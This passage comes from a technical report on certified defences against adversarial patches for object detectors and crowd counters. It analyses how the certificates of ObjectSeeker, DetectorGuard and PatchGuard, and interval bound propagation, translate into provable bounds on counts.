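Lowering τ treats more masked boxes as duplicates, which gives cleaner output but, by the formula, a weaker bound. The bound is at most τ, and reaches it only when the masked box matches the object exactly. At the default setting, ObjectSeeker therefore cannot certify that a box will cover more than 60% of an object.

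### How many objects receive a certificate

Certified recall is the share of labelled objects in a test set that have a certificate. Xiang and colleagues measured it for one square patch covering 1% of the pixels, with T = 0. They called a patch "over" when any of its pixels lay inside the object's box, "far" when it was more than 10% of the picture's height and width away from the object, and "close" otherwise. They set the detectors to find 80% of the objects in clean VOC pictures and 60% in clean MS-COCO pictures, as in DetectorGuard's tests.

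| Certified recall (%) | Far | Close | Over |
|---|---|---|---|
| VOC: ObjectSeeker with Swin | 68.0 | 55.2 | 22.5 |
| VOC: DetectorGuard with Swin | 31.2 | 23.0 | 10.4 |
| VOC: ObjectSeeker with YOLOR | 58.9 | 46.7 | 18.0 |
| VOC: DetectorGuard with YOLOR | 32.7 | 25.1 | 12.0 |
| MS-COCO: ObjectSeeker with Swin | 34.9 | 24.8 | 11.7 |
| MS-COCO: DetectorGuard with Swin | 11.4 | 6.8 | 2.4 |
| MS-COCO: ObjectSeeker with YOLOR | 41.5 | 28.8 | 15.5 |
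| MS-COCO: DetectorGuard with YOLOR | 13.7 | 8.0 | 3.0 |

This comparison understates ObjectSeeker's lead, because ObjectSeeker certifies the class of the box and DetectorGuard doesn't. When Xiang and colleagues made ObjectSeeker ignore classes too, its figures with Swin on VOC rose to 70.8%, 58.0% and 26.9%. With classes included, average precision with Swin on clean pictures fell only slightly, from 93.9% to 92.6% on VOC and from 69.6% to 68.9% on MS-COCO.

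An operator who can't rule out any patch location has to use the last column. Xiang and colleagues found that certified recall was the same for a patch anywhere in the image as for a patch over the object, since over the object is always the worst place. The higher figures apply only where something keeps patches away from the objects. For example, a fence or a height limit might stop people from attaching anything to passing lorries, but nothing similar stops a pedestrian from wearing a printed shirt.

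Small objects account for much of the shortfall. In VOC, 9.7% of objects are smaller than the patch, and in MS-COCO 47.2% are. A patch can completely cover most of these. On KITTI, where many objects are also small, ObjectSeeker with YOLOR certified 82.3% of objects against a far patch but only 10.3% against one over the object. This is a problem for counting, because most people and vehicles appear small in images of a whole square or a long stretch of road.

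When Xiang and colleagues enlarged the patch from 1% to 10% of the image, certified recall barely changed for far and close patches but fell steadily for patches over the object. The patch's shape had little effect. With YOLOR on VOC, they stretched the 1% patch into rectangles with aspect ratios from 16:1 to 1:16, and certified recall stayed between 58.8% and 58.9% for far patches and between 16.8% and 21.3% for patches over the object. They used the same masks for every size and shape. Each certificate also covers any smaller patch that fits inside the tested one, so the result for a square holds for a circle drawn inside it.

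### Two patches, and the cost of the masks

A single line cannot always separate an object from two patches. If one patch is to the left of a pedestrian and the other is to the right, masking one side of a vertical line cannot hide both patches without also hiding the pedestrian. Xiang and colleagues therefore tried all combinations of two masks from a set of 40, which can leave a strip or a corner of the picture in view. They tested this version with YOLOR on 200 VOC pictures against two patches, each covering 0.5% of the pixels. Certified recall was 51.7% when the patches were far from the object, 24.6% when they were close and 5.1% when they were over it. The total patch area was the same as in the main test, but dividing it between two patches made nearby objects much harder to protect.

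These two-patch figures are estimates, not certified results. A 600 × 1,000-pixel image allows more than 10¹¹ pairs of locations, and Xiang and colleagues checked only one pair in 2,500, so a pair they skipped might break a certificate. The error may be small, because neighbouring locations usually lie between the same lines and the same masks remove them, but the test does not measure it.

Even for one patch, the detector has to process 120 masked copies at k = 30, as well as the original image. More lines fit more tightly around the patch and so certify more objects, but the gains were minimal beyond 30. DetectorGuard takes about twice as long as an unprotected detector on one graphics processor, and almost no extra time on two. When less than about 20 times the detector's normal computation is available, DetectorGuard certifies more objects than ObjectSeeker.

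Several processors can share the masked copies. With k = 10 (40 copies, using a third of the default number of masks) and pictures 1,280 pixels wide, ObjectSeeker took 771 milliseconds per picture on one processor and 117 on eight. Shrinking the pictures to 640 pixels cut the eight-processor time to 40 milliseconds, fast enough for 25 frames a second, and lowered certified recall only from 58.8% to 58.4%. At 320 pixels, certified recall fell to 41.2%. Because the 40-millisecond speed depends on eight processors, a site with many cameras would more likely run the defence on a sample of frames, or on recorded video after the event. For slow-moving crowds, one protected count every few seconds might be enough.

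### Whether newer detectors have overtaken these figures

ObjectSeeker's results still appear to be the highest published certified recall for object detection under patch attacks. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compares eleven defences, of which only DetectorGuard and ObjectSeeker are certified. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) also describes ObjectSeeker by its original results. *Robust Object Detection Under Adversarial Patch Attacks in Vision* (2025) reports a "robust provable accuracy" for Ad_YOLO+, a detector that protects object-tracking drones. But this is a top-1 accuracy, which is normally used for classifiers, so it cannot be compared with certified recall.

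Certified defences for classifiers have since developed further. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (2026) trains a traffic-sign classifier on images covered by the same pairs of masks that its double-masking defence later uses. Xiang and colleagues did no special training for ObjectSeeker, but training a detector on partly masked images might help in a similar way, since ObjectSeeker's certificates depend on recognising objects from the parts that remain visible. ObjectSeeker also accepts any detector, so replacing YOLOR or Swin with a more recent one could raise the figures without changing the proof.

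Defences without certificates protect more objects against the patches that researchers have tried. Zheng and colleagues measured the average precision of person detection under hiding attacks on eleven detectors. It averaged 30.7% without a defence and 76.5% with NutNet, the best uncertified defence, though NutNet's worst case was 55.8%. They also found that adaptive attacks can substantially bypass existing defences. Average precision and certified recall measure different things, so these percentages cannot be compared with ObjectSeeker's. Even so, an operator facing a patch copied from the internet will probably preserve more of the count with an uncertified defence, while a certificate still holds against an attacker who has studied the system.

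ObjectSeeker's certificates assume a patch size, but the deployed system runs the same way whatever the size, and its standard masks assume only that there is a single patch. Zheng and colleagues are therefore only partly right about ObjectSeeker when they describe certified defences as limited by a predefined size and number of patches.

### Why T = 0 asks for very little

With T = 0, an object counts as certified if some correctly labelled box is sure to overlap it at all. Setting T to zero in the test and rearranging gives

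|b_m ∩ b_gt| > (1 − τ)·|b_m|.

At τ = 0.6, the test requires only that more than 40% of the masked box lies on the object, whatever the object's size. Suppose the detector finds a masked box of 200 pixels, 81 of which lie on an object of 5,000 pixels. The test succeeds, because 120 − 119 is greater than zero, but it guarantees an overlap of little more than one pixel.

On KITTI, ObjectSeeker with YOLOR certified 82.3% of the objects against a far patch, at a setting where it correctly detected only 80% of them without any attack. This is possible because certification requires only an IoA above zero, which is much easier to meet than the ordinary standard for a correct detection, an IoU above 0.5.

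Raising T separates strong certificates from weak ones. Xiang and colleagues averaged certified recall for YOLOR on VOC over the whole range of T and obtained 34.5% for far patches, 25.7% for close ones and 4.35% for patches over the object. Since the bound cannot exceed 0.6, an object can contribute to at most 60% of that range. If all the far-patch certificates had been as strong as the method allows, the average would have been 0.6 × 58.9% = 35.3%. The actual average of 34.5% is close to this, so nearly all of them were. The same calculation for patches over the object gives 10.8%, but the actual average was 4.35%, so many of those certificates guarantee only a small overlap.

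A higher T doesn't solve the main problem for counting, because IoA doesn't limit the size of the output box. Xiang and colleagues acknowledge that a box around the entire picture has an IoA of 1 with every object of its class. In a picture of forty people, a single box labelled "person" could therefore satisfy all forty certificates at any T, and the reported count would be one.

ObjectSeeker's pruning step would help produce this result. Suppose a patch caused the detector to draw one huge "person" box on the unmasked picture and no other boxes. Every correct box from the masked pictures would lie inside the huge one, so its IoA would be 1 and ObjectSeeker would discard it as a duplicate. DetectorGuard has the same weakness, because one box that spans the picture clears the whole objectness map and prevents an alarm. Neither proof rules out such a patch, though it may be difficult to print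 one that works on a real detector.

Xiang and colleagues also show that any defence that raises alarms can be converted into one that never does, while keeping every IoA certificate. Where the original would raise an alarm, the converted defence returns one box around the whole image for each class. Someone counting people would then get a wrong count instead of no count.

Xiang and colleagues nevertheless suggest that T = 0 could be good enough for object counting. That is reasonable for a single vehicle at a barrier, where any correctly labelled box gives the right count. For several objects of the same class, the proof would also have to show that each has its own box. A variant of ObjectSeeker that certifies IoU comes closer to this, because a box much larger than the object has a low IoU with it. However, its certificates cover only patches far from the object.

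## From certified objects to a certified count

A certificate for an object guarantees that the output contains a suitable box for it. Ten such certificates guarantee a count of ten only if the ten boxes are different. Xiang and colleagues certify objects only individually and neither state nor test a bound on the number of boxes, but several bounds follow from their definitions, their pruning rules and some elementary geometry.

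### Why IoA certificates do not add up

As in the earlier picture of forty people, one huge box can satisfy every IoA certificate for a class at any T, so together the certificates guarantee only that the count is at least one. Objects of different classes need different boxes because the IoA is zero when the labels differ, so certificates for people, cars and dogs together guarantee at least three boxes. PatchDEMUX's certificates of presence already guarantee at least one object per class without locating anything.

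An operator might try to rule out the huge box by capping box size. The cap would have to apply before pruning, since otherwise the huge box would delete the correct boxes as duplicates before the cap removed it. The system would also have to skip merging leftover boxes, since that could rebuild a large one. Suppose the system makes both changes, each person covers 5,000 pixels, no two people overlap, and no box may exceed 10,000 pixels. At T = 0.5, a box must cover more than 2,500 pixels of each person whose certificate it satisfies, so it can satisfy at most three certificates. Ten certificates then guarantee at least four boxes. However, skipping the merging step also leaves duplicates in the output during an attack, which inflates the count.

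### Why an IoU above one half is enough

IoU certificates do add up, provided that the objects do not overlap. Let b be a box in the output and g the true box of an object. If their IoU exceeds 0.5, then

|b ∩ g| > ½·|b ∪ g| ≥ ½·|b|,

so more than half of b lies on g. No box can have more than half of its area on each of two objects that share no pixels. Every certified object therefore has a box of its own, and n certificates guarantee n boxes.

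In a group of people, the true boxes often do overlap. Suppose two people of equal height stand side by side, each 100 pixels wide, and their boxes share 10 columns. A single box around both is 190 pixels wide and has an IoU of 100/190 = 0.53 with each person, so it satisfies both certificates. A higher threshold prevents this. One minus the IoU obeys the triangle inequality, as a distance does, so a box can have an IoU above t with both g₁ and g₂ only if

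IoU(g₁, g₂) > 2t − 1.

The two people have an IoU of 10/190 = 0.053 with each other, so certificates at t = 0.53 would guarantee two boxes. At t = 0.75, the guarantee holds for any two objects whose IoU with each other is at most 0.5.

The ObjectSeeker variant that certifies IoU uses t = 0.5 and treats masked boxes differently depending on their distance from the mask. If a box is more than 5% of the picture's width or height away, the mask has probably not affected it much, and boxes for the same object from different copies nearly coincide. The system therefore treats two of these boxes as duplicates only if their IoU exceeds 0.8. Boxes nearer the mask may show only part of an object, so the system prunes them by IoA as before, and they cannot support an IoU certificate.

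For a masked box well clear of the mask, let B be the area that it shares with the object, A the area of the object that it misses, and C the area of the box that lies off the object. If another box removes it as a duplicate, Xiang and colleagues prove that the other box's IoU with the object exceeds

(0.8·B − 0.2·C) / (A + B + C).

The certificate requires this bound to exceed 0.5, so even when C is zero, the masked box must cover more than 62.5% of the object. A box around the front half of a car could receive an IoA certificate but would fail this test. When a patch lies on or beside an object, the masks that hide the patch usually cut into the object or come very close to it. Xiang and colleagues report IoU results only for far patches.

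| Certified recall against far patches (%) | IoA above 0 | IoU above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| VOC, YOLOR | 58.9 | 48.3 |
| VOC, Swin | 68.0 | 34.9 |
| MS-COCO, YOLOR | 41.5 | 37.8 |
| MS-COCO, Swin | 34.9 | 28.6 |

Swin certifies more VOC objects than YOLOR under IoA, the weaker standard, but far fewer under the standard that supports a count. The IoA figures are therefore a poor basis for choosing a detector for certified counting. With YOLOR, the stricter pruning kept average precision on clean images within two points of the undefended detector's, at 92.8% on VOC and 69.2% on MS-COCO.

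Xiang and colleagues classify defences against hiding attacks by whether they may raise an alarm instead of returning a prediction, and by whether they guarantee IoA or IoU. The table adds the count that each kind of guarantee implies when n objects of one class are certified and do not overlap.

| | Alarm allowed | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| IoA | DetectorGuard: one box of any class, or an alarm | ObjectSeeker: one box of the right class |
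| IoU above 0.5 | No defence listed: n boxes, or an alarm | ObjectSeeker's IoU variant: n boxes, if the patch is far from all n objects |

Some defences do not protect class labels. DetectorGuard is one of these, so a patch could make it label a person as a dog without raising an alarm, and its certificates give no lower limit on a count of people alone.

A defence that filled the empty cell would suit a counter with a human supervisor, and it may be easier to build than one without alarms. Allowing alarms does not make the task easier under IoA, because a defence can output a picture-sized box instead of raising an alarm. Such a box cannot replace an alarm under IoU when the object is small, because their IoU would be low.

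### Counting location by location

A count can have a good lower bound even when no object is certified, because an object loses its certificate if its proof fails at any patch location. Suppose a picture shows five well-separated cars, and the IoU proof for each car fails only where the patch covers that car. Certified recall is zero, since every car's proof fails somewhere. But the patch can cover only one car at a time, so at least four proofs hold wherever it lies, and the system reports at least four cars.

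To write this as a formula, let a_i(r) be 1 if the proof for object i works for a patch at location r, and 0 if it fails. For objects that do not overlap, the lower limit of the count interval is

L = min_r Σ_i a_i(r) ≥ Σ_i min_r a_i(r).

The right-hand side is the number of objects with an ordinary certificate. It is zero for the five cars because it is computed as if the patch could be in five places at once.

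*Localized Randomized Smoothing for Collective Robustness Certification* (Schuchardt, Wollschläger et al., 2022) gives the general form of this inequality for models that predict many labels from one input, such as a network that labels every pixel. The paper calls the right-hand side the naive collective certificate. PatchDEMUX applies the same reasoning to classes when it assumes a single patch.

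The two sides can also be equal. Schuchardt and colleagues consider an attacker who may change the whole image by a limited total amount, and each label is proven safe up to some radius. A single change of the maximum size exceeds every smaller radius at once, so both sides are equal. The attack is harder when different labels depend on different regions of the image. *Collective Robustness Certificates* (2023), which first appeared in 2021, uses this for networks whose outputs have small receptive fields. Schuchardt and colleagues extend it to outputs that only depend more on some regions than on others. In both cases the attacker divides a limited budget among the regions, and finding the worst division requires an integer program. For a single patch, trying every location is enough.

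ObjectSeeker's certification procedure already checks each object against one patch location after another, but stops at the first failure. Recording the result for every location would give L. This adds little computation, because the detector's output on the masked copies doesn't depend on which patch location is being checked. Many locations are also equivalent, because the same masks hide the patch. As a patch slides along one axis past 30 lines, the set of masks that hide it changes at most 60 times, so the two axes give at most 61 × 61 = 3,721 different cases, compared with 811,801 locations for a 100 × 100-pixel patch in a 1,000 × 1,000-pixel image.

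In a dense crowd, every possible patch location is close to someone. The patch in the earlier example covers columns and rows 400 to 499 of a picture 1,000 pixels square. The nearest lines that clear it are at 396 and 528, and the IoU variant needs another 50 pixels between the mask and the object, so the proof fails for anyone who overlaps a square about 232 pixels wide. If 200 people, each 20 pixels wide and 50 tall, are spread evenly over the picture, about 14 of them overlap that square. The patch itself touches only about four people, but L is at most about 186 even if every other proof holds. If the same 200 people crowd into a quarter of the picture around the patch, about 57 proofs fail and L is at most about 143.

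Crowding also makes the true boxes overlap, so the IoU argument no longer guarantees a separate box for each person. The operator can still get a valid limit by choosing, at each location, a set of certified people whose true boxes do not overlap and counting only those people. Where people stand several deep, that set may include only a small part of the crowd.

### No upper limit on false boxes

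L is only the lower end of a certified count interval. ObjectSeeker always outputs its base boxes, and an attacker may be able to add false ones to them. The proof doesn't limit how many, so the only upper limit is any cap the detector's software puts on the number of boxes it outputs. DetectorGuard's alarm doesn't prevent false boxes either, because it ignores boxes over empty parts of the objectness map.

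Xiang and colleagues regard IoU certificates without alarms as the ultimate goal for robust detection. They compare this goal to list decoding, in which a receiver turns a corrupted message into a list of candidates that is sure to include the original. A list of boxes that includes a good match for each of ten people meets the goal even if it contains fifty other boxes. The extra boxes may be tolerable in a car, where they cause unnecessary braking, but they make the total meaningless as a count of people.

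An attack can add and remove boxes at the same time. *DPatch* (2018) describes a 40 × 40 pixel patch that made a detector report the patch as an object and miss everything else in the picture. With a less extreme attack, the added and missing boxes could cancel out in the total, so a plausible count doesn't show that the boxes are correct.

Xiang and Mittal propose running a robust image classifier on each box and discarding the boxes it labels as background. This will probably work when the patch fills little or none of a false box, because most of the classifier's input is then clean. If the patch fills most of the box, the box may be kept. They accept this because a patch has no correct class, but the count would still include an extra object. They describe the method as an empirical defence and do not prove a limit on false boxes. Neither of the two certified defences that Zheng and colleagues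 compare covers appearing attacks.

The missing upper limit is hard to add because of how ObjectSeeker combines its copies. A correct box from a single clean copy is enough to protect an object, which supports the lower limit but also lets in false boxes from any copy that shows the patch. Suppose instead that the system kept a box only if the detector found it in every copy whose mask was well clear of it. A false box far from the patch would then have to appear in a copy that hid the patch, so an attacker could add boxes only near the patch. But the attacker could delete any real box by using the patch to spoil one of the copies in which the box remained visible. A system could apply both rules and report two totals, the first protected from below and the second, with a minimum box size, from above. Xiang and colleagues test only the first rule.

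### What an alarm does to a count

DetectorGuard returns no boxes when it raises an alarm, so Xiang and Mittal score a clean picture that triggers a false alarm as if the system had missed every object in it. A counter that records an alarm as zero undercounts in the same way. If a camera sees ten vehicles in every frame and 4% of the frames trigger false alarms, the recorded average is 9.6. Recording "no count" instead avoids this error, and the valid interval for that frame runs from zero to the largest count the system could report.

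Leaving out the frames with alarms can still bias an average. A busy frame has more objects that the detector might miss, so it has more chances to trigger a false alarm. If each object independently had a 1% chance of triggering one, a frame with 5 objects would raise an alarm 4.9% of the time and a frame with 50 objects 39.5% of the time. The remaining frames would then show fewer people on average than the full footage, and the busiest moments, which matter most for crowd safety, would be the most likely to be left out.

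An alarm could nevertheless support a strong guarantee. Putting a count in place of the label in the definition of certified detection from *CrossCert* (2024) gives

c(x') ≠ c(x) ⟹ alarm, for every x' in the threat set.

With this guarantee, any count produced without an alarm would equal the count without the patch. DetectorGuard falls well short of this, because a patch can add boxes or replace ten boxes with one without raising an alarm.

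### From a test-set average to one picture

A certified recall of 48.3% doesn't guarantee that the system will report at least 48 of the 100 people in a particular picture. If all ten objects in one test picture are certified and none of the ten in another are, the certified recall is 50%, but the second picture has no guarantee. Large objects are easier to certify than small ones, so certified recall may be much lower for a wide view of a public square than for the test set. ObjectSeeker's certification procedure can't be used to certify a live picture, because it needs annotated objects. Zhou and colleagues close a similar gap with MRCert, but only for single labels.

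A lower limit on the number of boxes, however, doesn't need annotations. Xiang and colleagues do not give one, but it follows from the pruning in their IoU variant. For each patch location, one collects the masked boxes that are well clear of the masks in the copies that hide the patch, then chooses from them a set of boxes of the class being counted in which no two have an IoU above 0.6. Each chosen box either appears in the final output or was replaced by an output box whose IoU with it exceeds 0.8. By the triangle inequality, one output box can account for two chosen boxes only if their IoU with each other exceeds 2 × 0.8 − 1 = 0.6, and no two chosen boxes overlap that much. The output therefore contains at least as many boxes as the set, and the smallest set size over all patch locations is a valid L.

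This works even if the image already contains a patch. The patch's true location is among those tested, and the copies that hide it are the same as they would be without the attack. The attacker therefore can't raise L above the number of boxes the detector finds in those copies. Because the threat set is symmetric, L is also a lower bound on the count the system would have reported for the clean scene.

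This limit applies to boxes, so the detector's ordinary mistakes count towards it. If the detector boxes a whole cyclist in one copy and only the upper body in another, the set may include both. Choosing only boxes that don't overlap at all makes this double counting less likely, but it also leaves out people who stand partly behind others.

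## Deterministic bounds on a density map

A patch can add any number of false boxes to ObjectSeeker's output, so a count of boxes has a provable lower limit but no useful upper limit. A density map's count can have both because it is a sum over cells, so limiting how many cells a patch can affect and how much each cell's value can change also limits the change in the count. Neither step involves random sampling, unlike Wu and colleagues' certificate for crowd counters.

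### How many cells a patch can reach

DetectorGuard's limit on the cells that a patch can influence comes from an earlier defence for classifiers, which Xiang, Bhagoji and colleagues (2020), in *PatchGuard*, designed around small receptive fields. For a patch p pixels wide and square receptive fields r pixels wide that start s pixels apart, it is

n = ⌈(p + r − 1) / s⌉

cells along each axis. To see why, let the patch cover pixels a to a + p − 1 along one axis. It overlaps a cell's square only if the square starts somewhere between pixel a − r + 1 and pixel a + p − 1. That range holds p + r − 1 pixels, and only every s-th pixel is the start of a square.

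The formula gives a useful limit only when r is small. In ResNet-50, a standard classifier, each cell depends on a square 483 pixels wide, which is larger than the 224-pixel pictures it usually receives. When Xiang and colleagues attacked it with patches covering 3% of each ImageNet picture, the share of cells that predicted a wrong label rose from 59.9% to 84.4%, and the network mislabelled 99.9% of the pictures. BagNet is a version of ResNet-50 that replaces many of the 3 × 3 filters with 1 × 1 filters, which reduces the width of the squares to 33, 17 or 9 pixels.

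They also found that patches tend to produce extremely large values in the cells they reach. Ordinary classifiers average their cells, so a few such values can decide the label. A density map has the same weakness because a single uncapped cell can add any number of people to the count.

### Capping every cell

PatchGuard certifies labels but gives no bound for a count. The count bounds below, for capped cells, masked maps and tiles, are derived from its formula and proofs. The numbers illustrate the arithmetic and are not measured performance.

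Suppose the last layer of a counter clips every cell to a value between 0 and v. Let D(w) be the sum of the density map over a window w of n × n cells, the most that a patch at one location can reach. The attacker can at worst set all these cells to 0 or all of them to v, and cannot change any other cell. The certified count interval is therefore

L = c(x) − max_w D(w)

U = c(x) + n²v − min_w D(w),

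where w runs over all the windows that a patch might reach. Neither limit is more than n²v away from the reported count.

Wu and colleagues tested patches including a square 81 pixels wide. If the receptive field is r = 33 pixels wide and the stride is s = 8 pixels, then (81 + 33 − 1)/8 = 14.1, which rounds up to 15, so the patch affects at most 15 cells per axis, or 225 cells. With a cap of 0.5 people per cell, it can add at most 112.5 people to the count.

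On ShanghaiTech part A, this patch raised MCNN's mean absolute error from 110.20 to 317.71 and CSRNet's from 68.20 to 312.48. The capped counter's error could rise by at most 112.5. It would therefore be more accurate than CSRNet under this attack as long as its error on clean images was below about 200, but if that error was near 200, CSRNet would be more accurate on clean images.

The bound is proportional to the cap, so the cap should be no higher than the densest real crowd requires. With a stride of 8 pixels, each cell represents 64 pixels of the image, and a cap of 0.5 allows a very dense crowd of one person per 128 pixels. If the densest crowd a camera sees has 0.1 people per cell, a cap of 0.1 lowers the bound to 22.5 people. A cap set too low makes the system undercount the most crowded places, where an accurate count matters most for safety.

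The bound also depends on the shape and number of patches. A strip 729 pixels long and 9 pixels wide has the same area as the 81-pixel square, but it reaches up to 96 × 6 = 576 cells and could add 288 people at the original cap. Two separate 81-pixel squares could add 225. In the formula, p is the width of the patch when the image enters the network, and earlier processing may have enlarged the patch by then.

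Because the patch threat set is symmetric, the operator can also compute this interval from an image that already contains a patch. For example, suppose the system would report 310 people without the patch, including 2.5 in the window that the patch reaches. The attacker fills this window to its limit of 112.5, and the count rises to 420. If some other window is empty, the interval computed from the attacked map is [307.5, 532.5], which contains 310.

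Computing the bounds requires no annotations, and the only extra work is adding up windows of cells after a single run of the network. ObjectSeeker requires 120 additional runs by default. In PatchGuard's timing tests, BagNet-17 took 12.1 milliseconds per picture and ResNet-50 took 11.8, so small receptive fields add almost no time.

### Leaving out the fullest window

PatchGuard, by Xiang and colleagues, sets negative values to zero, then removes the window with the most evidence for each class before adding up the rest. It does not rely on a cap, since a window with enough false evidence to change the label is also the window that the defence removes.

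The same rule can protect a count. Let M be the largest number of people in any window of the clean map, and suppose the system subtracts the count in the fullest window from the total. However many people the attacker adds to the patch's window, the system removes at least as many people as that window holds, so the reported count cannot exceed the number of people outside it in the clean map. The attacker can also empty the patch's window while the system removes another, so the reported count can fall at most 2M below the clean total.

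If the clean map contains 300 people, with at most 40 in any window, the system outputs a count of 260 without an attack and between 220 and 300 under attack. An attack can therefore shift the count by at most 40 people in either direction without any cap, compared with a possible increase of 112.5 under the cap of 0.5.

The system always leaves out its most crowded window, even when there is no patch. Adding a fixed correction would remove the bias on average, but it would be wrong for any particular picture. In live images, an attacker who puts 1,000 false people in one window barely changes the reported count, because the system removes them. But the upper limit computed from the attacked map rises by about 1,000, because the operator cannot be sure that these people were false and that the patch did not hide real ones elsewhere. A cap restores a useful upper limit, so the two methods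 work better together.

### Counting in separate tiles

Cutting the picture into tiles and running a counter on each one separately also limits a patch's reach. A picture of 1,024 × 768 pixels divides into 8 × 6 = 48 tiles of 128 × 128 pixels. In the formula, r and s are both 128, so a patch 81 pixels wide, or any square patch up to 129 pixels wide, can touch at most two tiles per axis and four in all. If the system caps each tile's count at 20, the patch can change the total by at most 80 people in either direction.

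The actual tile counts give a tighter interval. Suppose the total is 300, the fullest block of 2 × 2 tiles holds 61 people and the emptiest holds 5. The patch can remove at most 61 people or add at most 75, so the interval is [239, 375]. As with capped cells, this calculation is valid even if the picture already contains a patch.

Tiling works with any type of counter, including one with a huge receptive field, because each input contains only one tile. The tiles must be completely separate. If the software first adjusts the brightness of the whole picture according to its average, a patch in one tile can alter all 48. Even without a patch, the counter may double-count or miss people who straddle a border between tiles.

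The bound of 80 is lower than 112.5 only because the caps differ. A cap of 20 people per tile is equivalent to 0.078 people per 8 × 8-pixel cell. At that cap, the network with 33-pixel squares would limit the increase to 17.6 people. Tiles give a looser bound at an equivalent cap because a patch that crosses the corner of a tile could corrupt the tile's whole count.

### The accuracy cost of small receptive fields

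The main argument for tiles is that restricting a network's receptive field can make it much less accurate. Xiang and colleagues report that ResNet-50 labels 76.1% of clean ImageNet pictures correctly, while BagNet labels only 56.5% before any defence is added. The gap is much smaller on ImageNette, a set of ten ImageNet classes. The table gives the ImageNette accuracies and the count bound for an 81-pixel patch, assuming for every network that the squares start 8 pixels apart and the cap is 0.5.

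| Receptive field (pixels) | Cells reached | Most people added | Correct labels on ImageNette (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 144 | 72 | 92.5 |
| 17 | 169 | 84.5 | 95.9 |
| 33 | 225 | 112.5 | 97.2 |
| 483 | 5,041 | 2,520.5 | 99.6 |

Shrinking the receptive field from 483 pixels to 33 removes over 95% of the possible increase in the count. Shrinking it further to 9 pixels removes only about a third of what is left, because by then the increase depends mostly on the width of the patch. This second reduction also lowers accuracy by almost five points.

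Caps also lower accuracy, especially in networks with small receptive fields. When Xiang and colleagues capped the evidence in each cell at 5, accuracy on ImageNette fell from 99.5% to 99.0% for ResNet-50, but from 92.5% to 73.8% for BagNet-9. They explain that only a few cells in a network with small receptive fields detect the right class, and these need large values to outweigh the others. A density map spreads its total over many cells, so a counter may tolerate a cap better.

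How far these results apply to counting is uncertain. Telling a thousand classes apart often requires a view of the whole object, while a square 33 pixels wide can contain the entire head of a distant pedestrian, though only part of someone close to the camera. DetectorGuard's BagNet missed many objects that an ordinary detector found, which suggests some loss of accuracy is likely.

Training can recover part of the certified performance. When Xiang and colleagues trained BagNet-17 while masking the window with the strongest evidence for the correct class, the share of ImageNet images certified against a 2% patch rose from 13.3% to 26.0%, with no loss of clean accuracy. A counter that leaves out the window with the highest count could be trained in a similar way, but it would have to learn to estimate how many people are in that window.

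*ScaleCert*, by Han, Xu and colleagues, avoids small receptive fields. It keeps only the strongest neurons in an early layer and checks whether the label changes as a mask moves across the places that feed those neurons. It certified 60.4% of ImageNet pictures against a patch covering 1% of the pixels, compared with 20.5% to 36.3% for the earlier defences listed in the paper. But the 60.4% is for detecting an attack, so a counter built this way might give no count while a patch was in view.

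### Passing intervals through a network

The capped-cell bound treats every cell the patch reaches as fully controlled by the attacker. Interval bound propagation instead computes a limit on how far each cell's value can change. It starts with lower and upper limits for every pixel and derives each layer's limits from those of the previous layer.

For a layer that multiplies its inputs by weights and adds the results, the lowest output combines the lowest inputs for positive weights with the highest inputs for negative ones. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), a survey of attacks and defences, writes this as

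l′ = W₊l + W₋u

u′ = W₊u + W₋l,

where l and u are the input limits, W₊ keeps the positive weights and W₋ the negative ones. A constant added by the layer shifts both limits equally.

Take two pixels with values x₁ = 0.5 and x₂ = 0.2, each of which the attacker can change by up to 0.1. Their intervals are [0.4, 0.6] and [0.1, 0.3]. For a neuron that computes 2x₁ − 3x₂, the limits are

2 × 0.4 − 3 × 0.3 = −0.1

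2 × 0.6 − 3 × 0.1 = 0.9.

Most networks then apply a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. A ReLU never reverses the order of two numbers, so applying it to each limit gives the new interval, [0, 0.9]. The clean value is 0.4.

A second neuron computes x₁ − x₂ and has the interval [0.1, 0.5]. If the next layer subtracts the second neuron from the first, the rule gives limits of 0 − 0.5 = −0.5 and 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. No pixel values produce either limit. The first neuron reaches 0.9 only when x₁ = 0.6 and x₂ = 0.1, but the second then equals 0.5, not the 0.1 used in the upper limit. The true range is [−0.15, 0.4], less than half as wide.

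Interval propagation does not track dependencies between values at any layer, so the limits are valid but can become extremely loose in a deep network. For a density map, the last step adds the lower limits of all the cells to get L and the upper limits to get U. This again assumes that every cell can reach its worst value at the same time.

### A crowd counter trained for narrow intervals

A network can learn weights that keep its intervals narrow. *Bound Tightening Network for Robust Crowd Counting*, a 2024 preprint, applies this idea to MCNN. The threat set contains every image whose pixel values each differ from the original by at most ε. With ε = 1/255, each value can change by at most one step on the 0 to 255 scale.

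Training minimises a weighted sum of the ordinary error of the density map, the largest error that the interval allows in each cell, and a penalty on the absolute size of the weights. The preprint justifies the penalty with a theorem, but leaves the proof to its code repository. The theorem states that if no pixel changes by more than ε, then no cell changes by more than ε multiplied, for each layer, by the largest sum of absolute weights entering any one neuron in that layer. Smaller weights therefore tighten this limit. In the two-pixel example, the sums are 5 and 2, so the output can change by at most 0.1 × 5 × 2 = 1.

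The network trains for 50 passes through the data on the ordinary error and the penalty. Over the next 150 passes, the weight on the interval error gradually rises to equal the weight on the ordinary error, and the two weights stay equal for the last 200.

For each test picture, the evaluation measures the distance from the true number of people to L and to U. The larger distance is the worst-case error, since no picture in the threat set can produce a count further from the truth. The table gives the average worst-case error over the test pictures in ShanghaiTech part A.

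| Mean absolute error, people per picture | Normal training | Bound Tightening Network | Without the weight penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 110.15 | 120.61 | 126.72 |
| Worst case, ε = 1/255 | 2,967.50 | 157.24 | 1,031.09 |
| Worst case, ε = 3/255 | 20,883.33 | 235.54 | 5,448.97 |
| Worst case, ε = 5/255 | 49,628.48 | 326.56 | 12,842.08 |

The certified network makes slightly larger errors on clean pictures, but noise of one brightness step (1/255) can add at most 36.63 people to its average error, a bound that applies to the count itself. On part B, which shows less crowded streets, the clean error rose from 25.21 to 35.42, while the worst-case error at 1/255 fell from 667.31 to 39.25.

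The figures for normal training show that interval propagation can prove little about a network that was not trained for it. They do not show that faint noise can make MCNN miscount by thousands, because the actual worst case may be far smaller. The table also does not show how much of the improvement comes from a more robust network and how much from a tighter proof.

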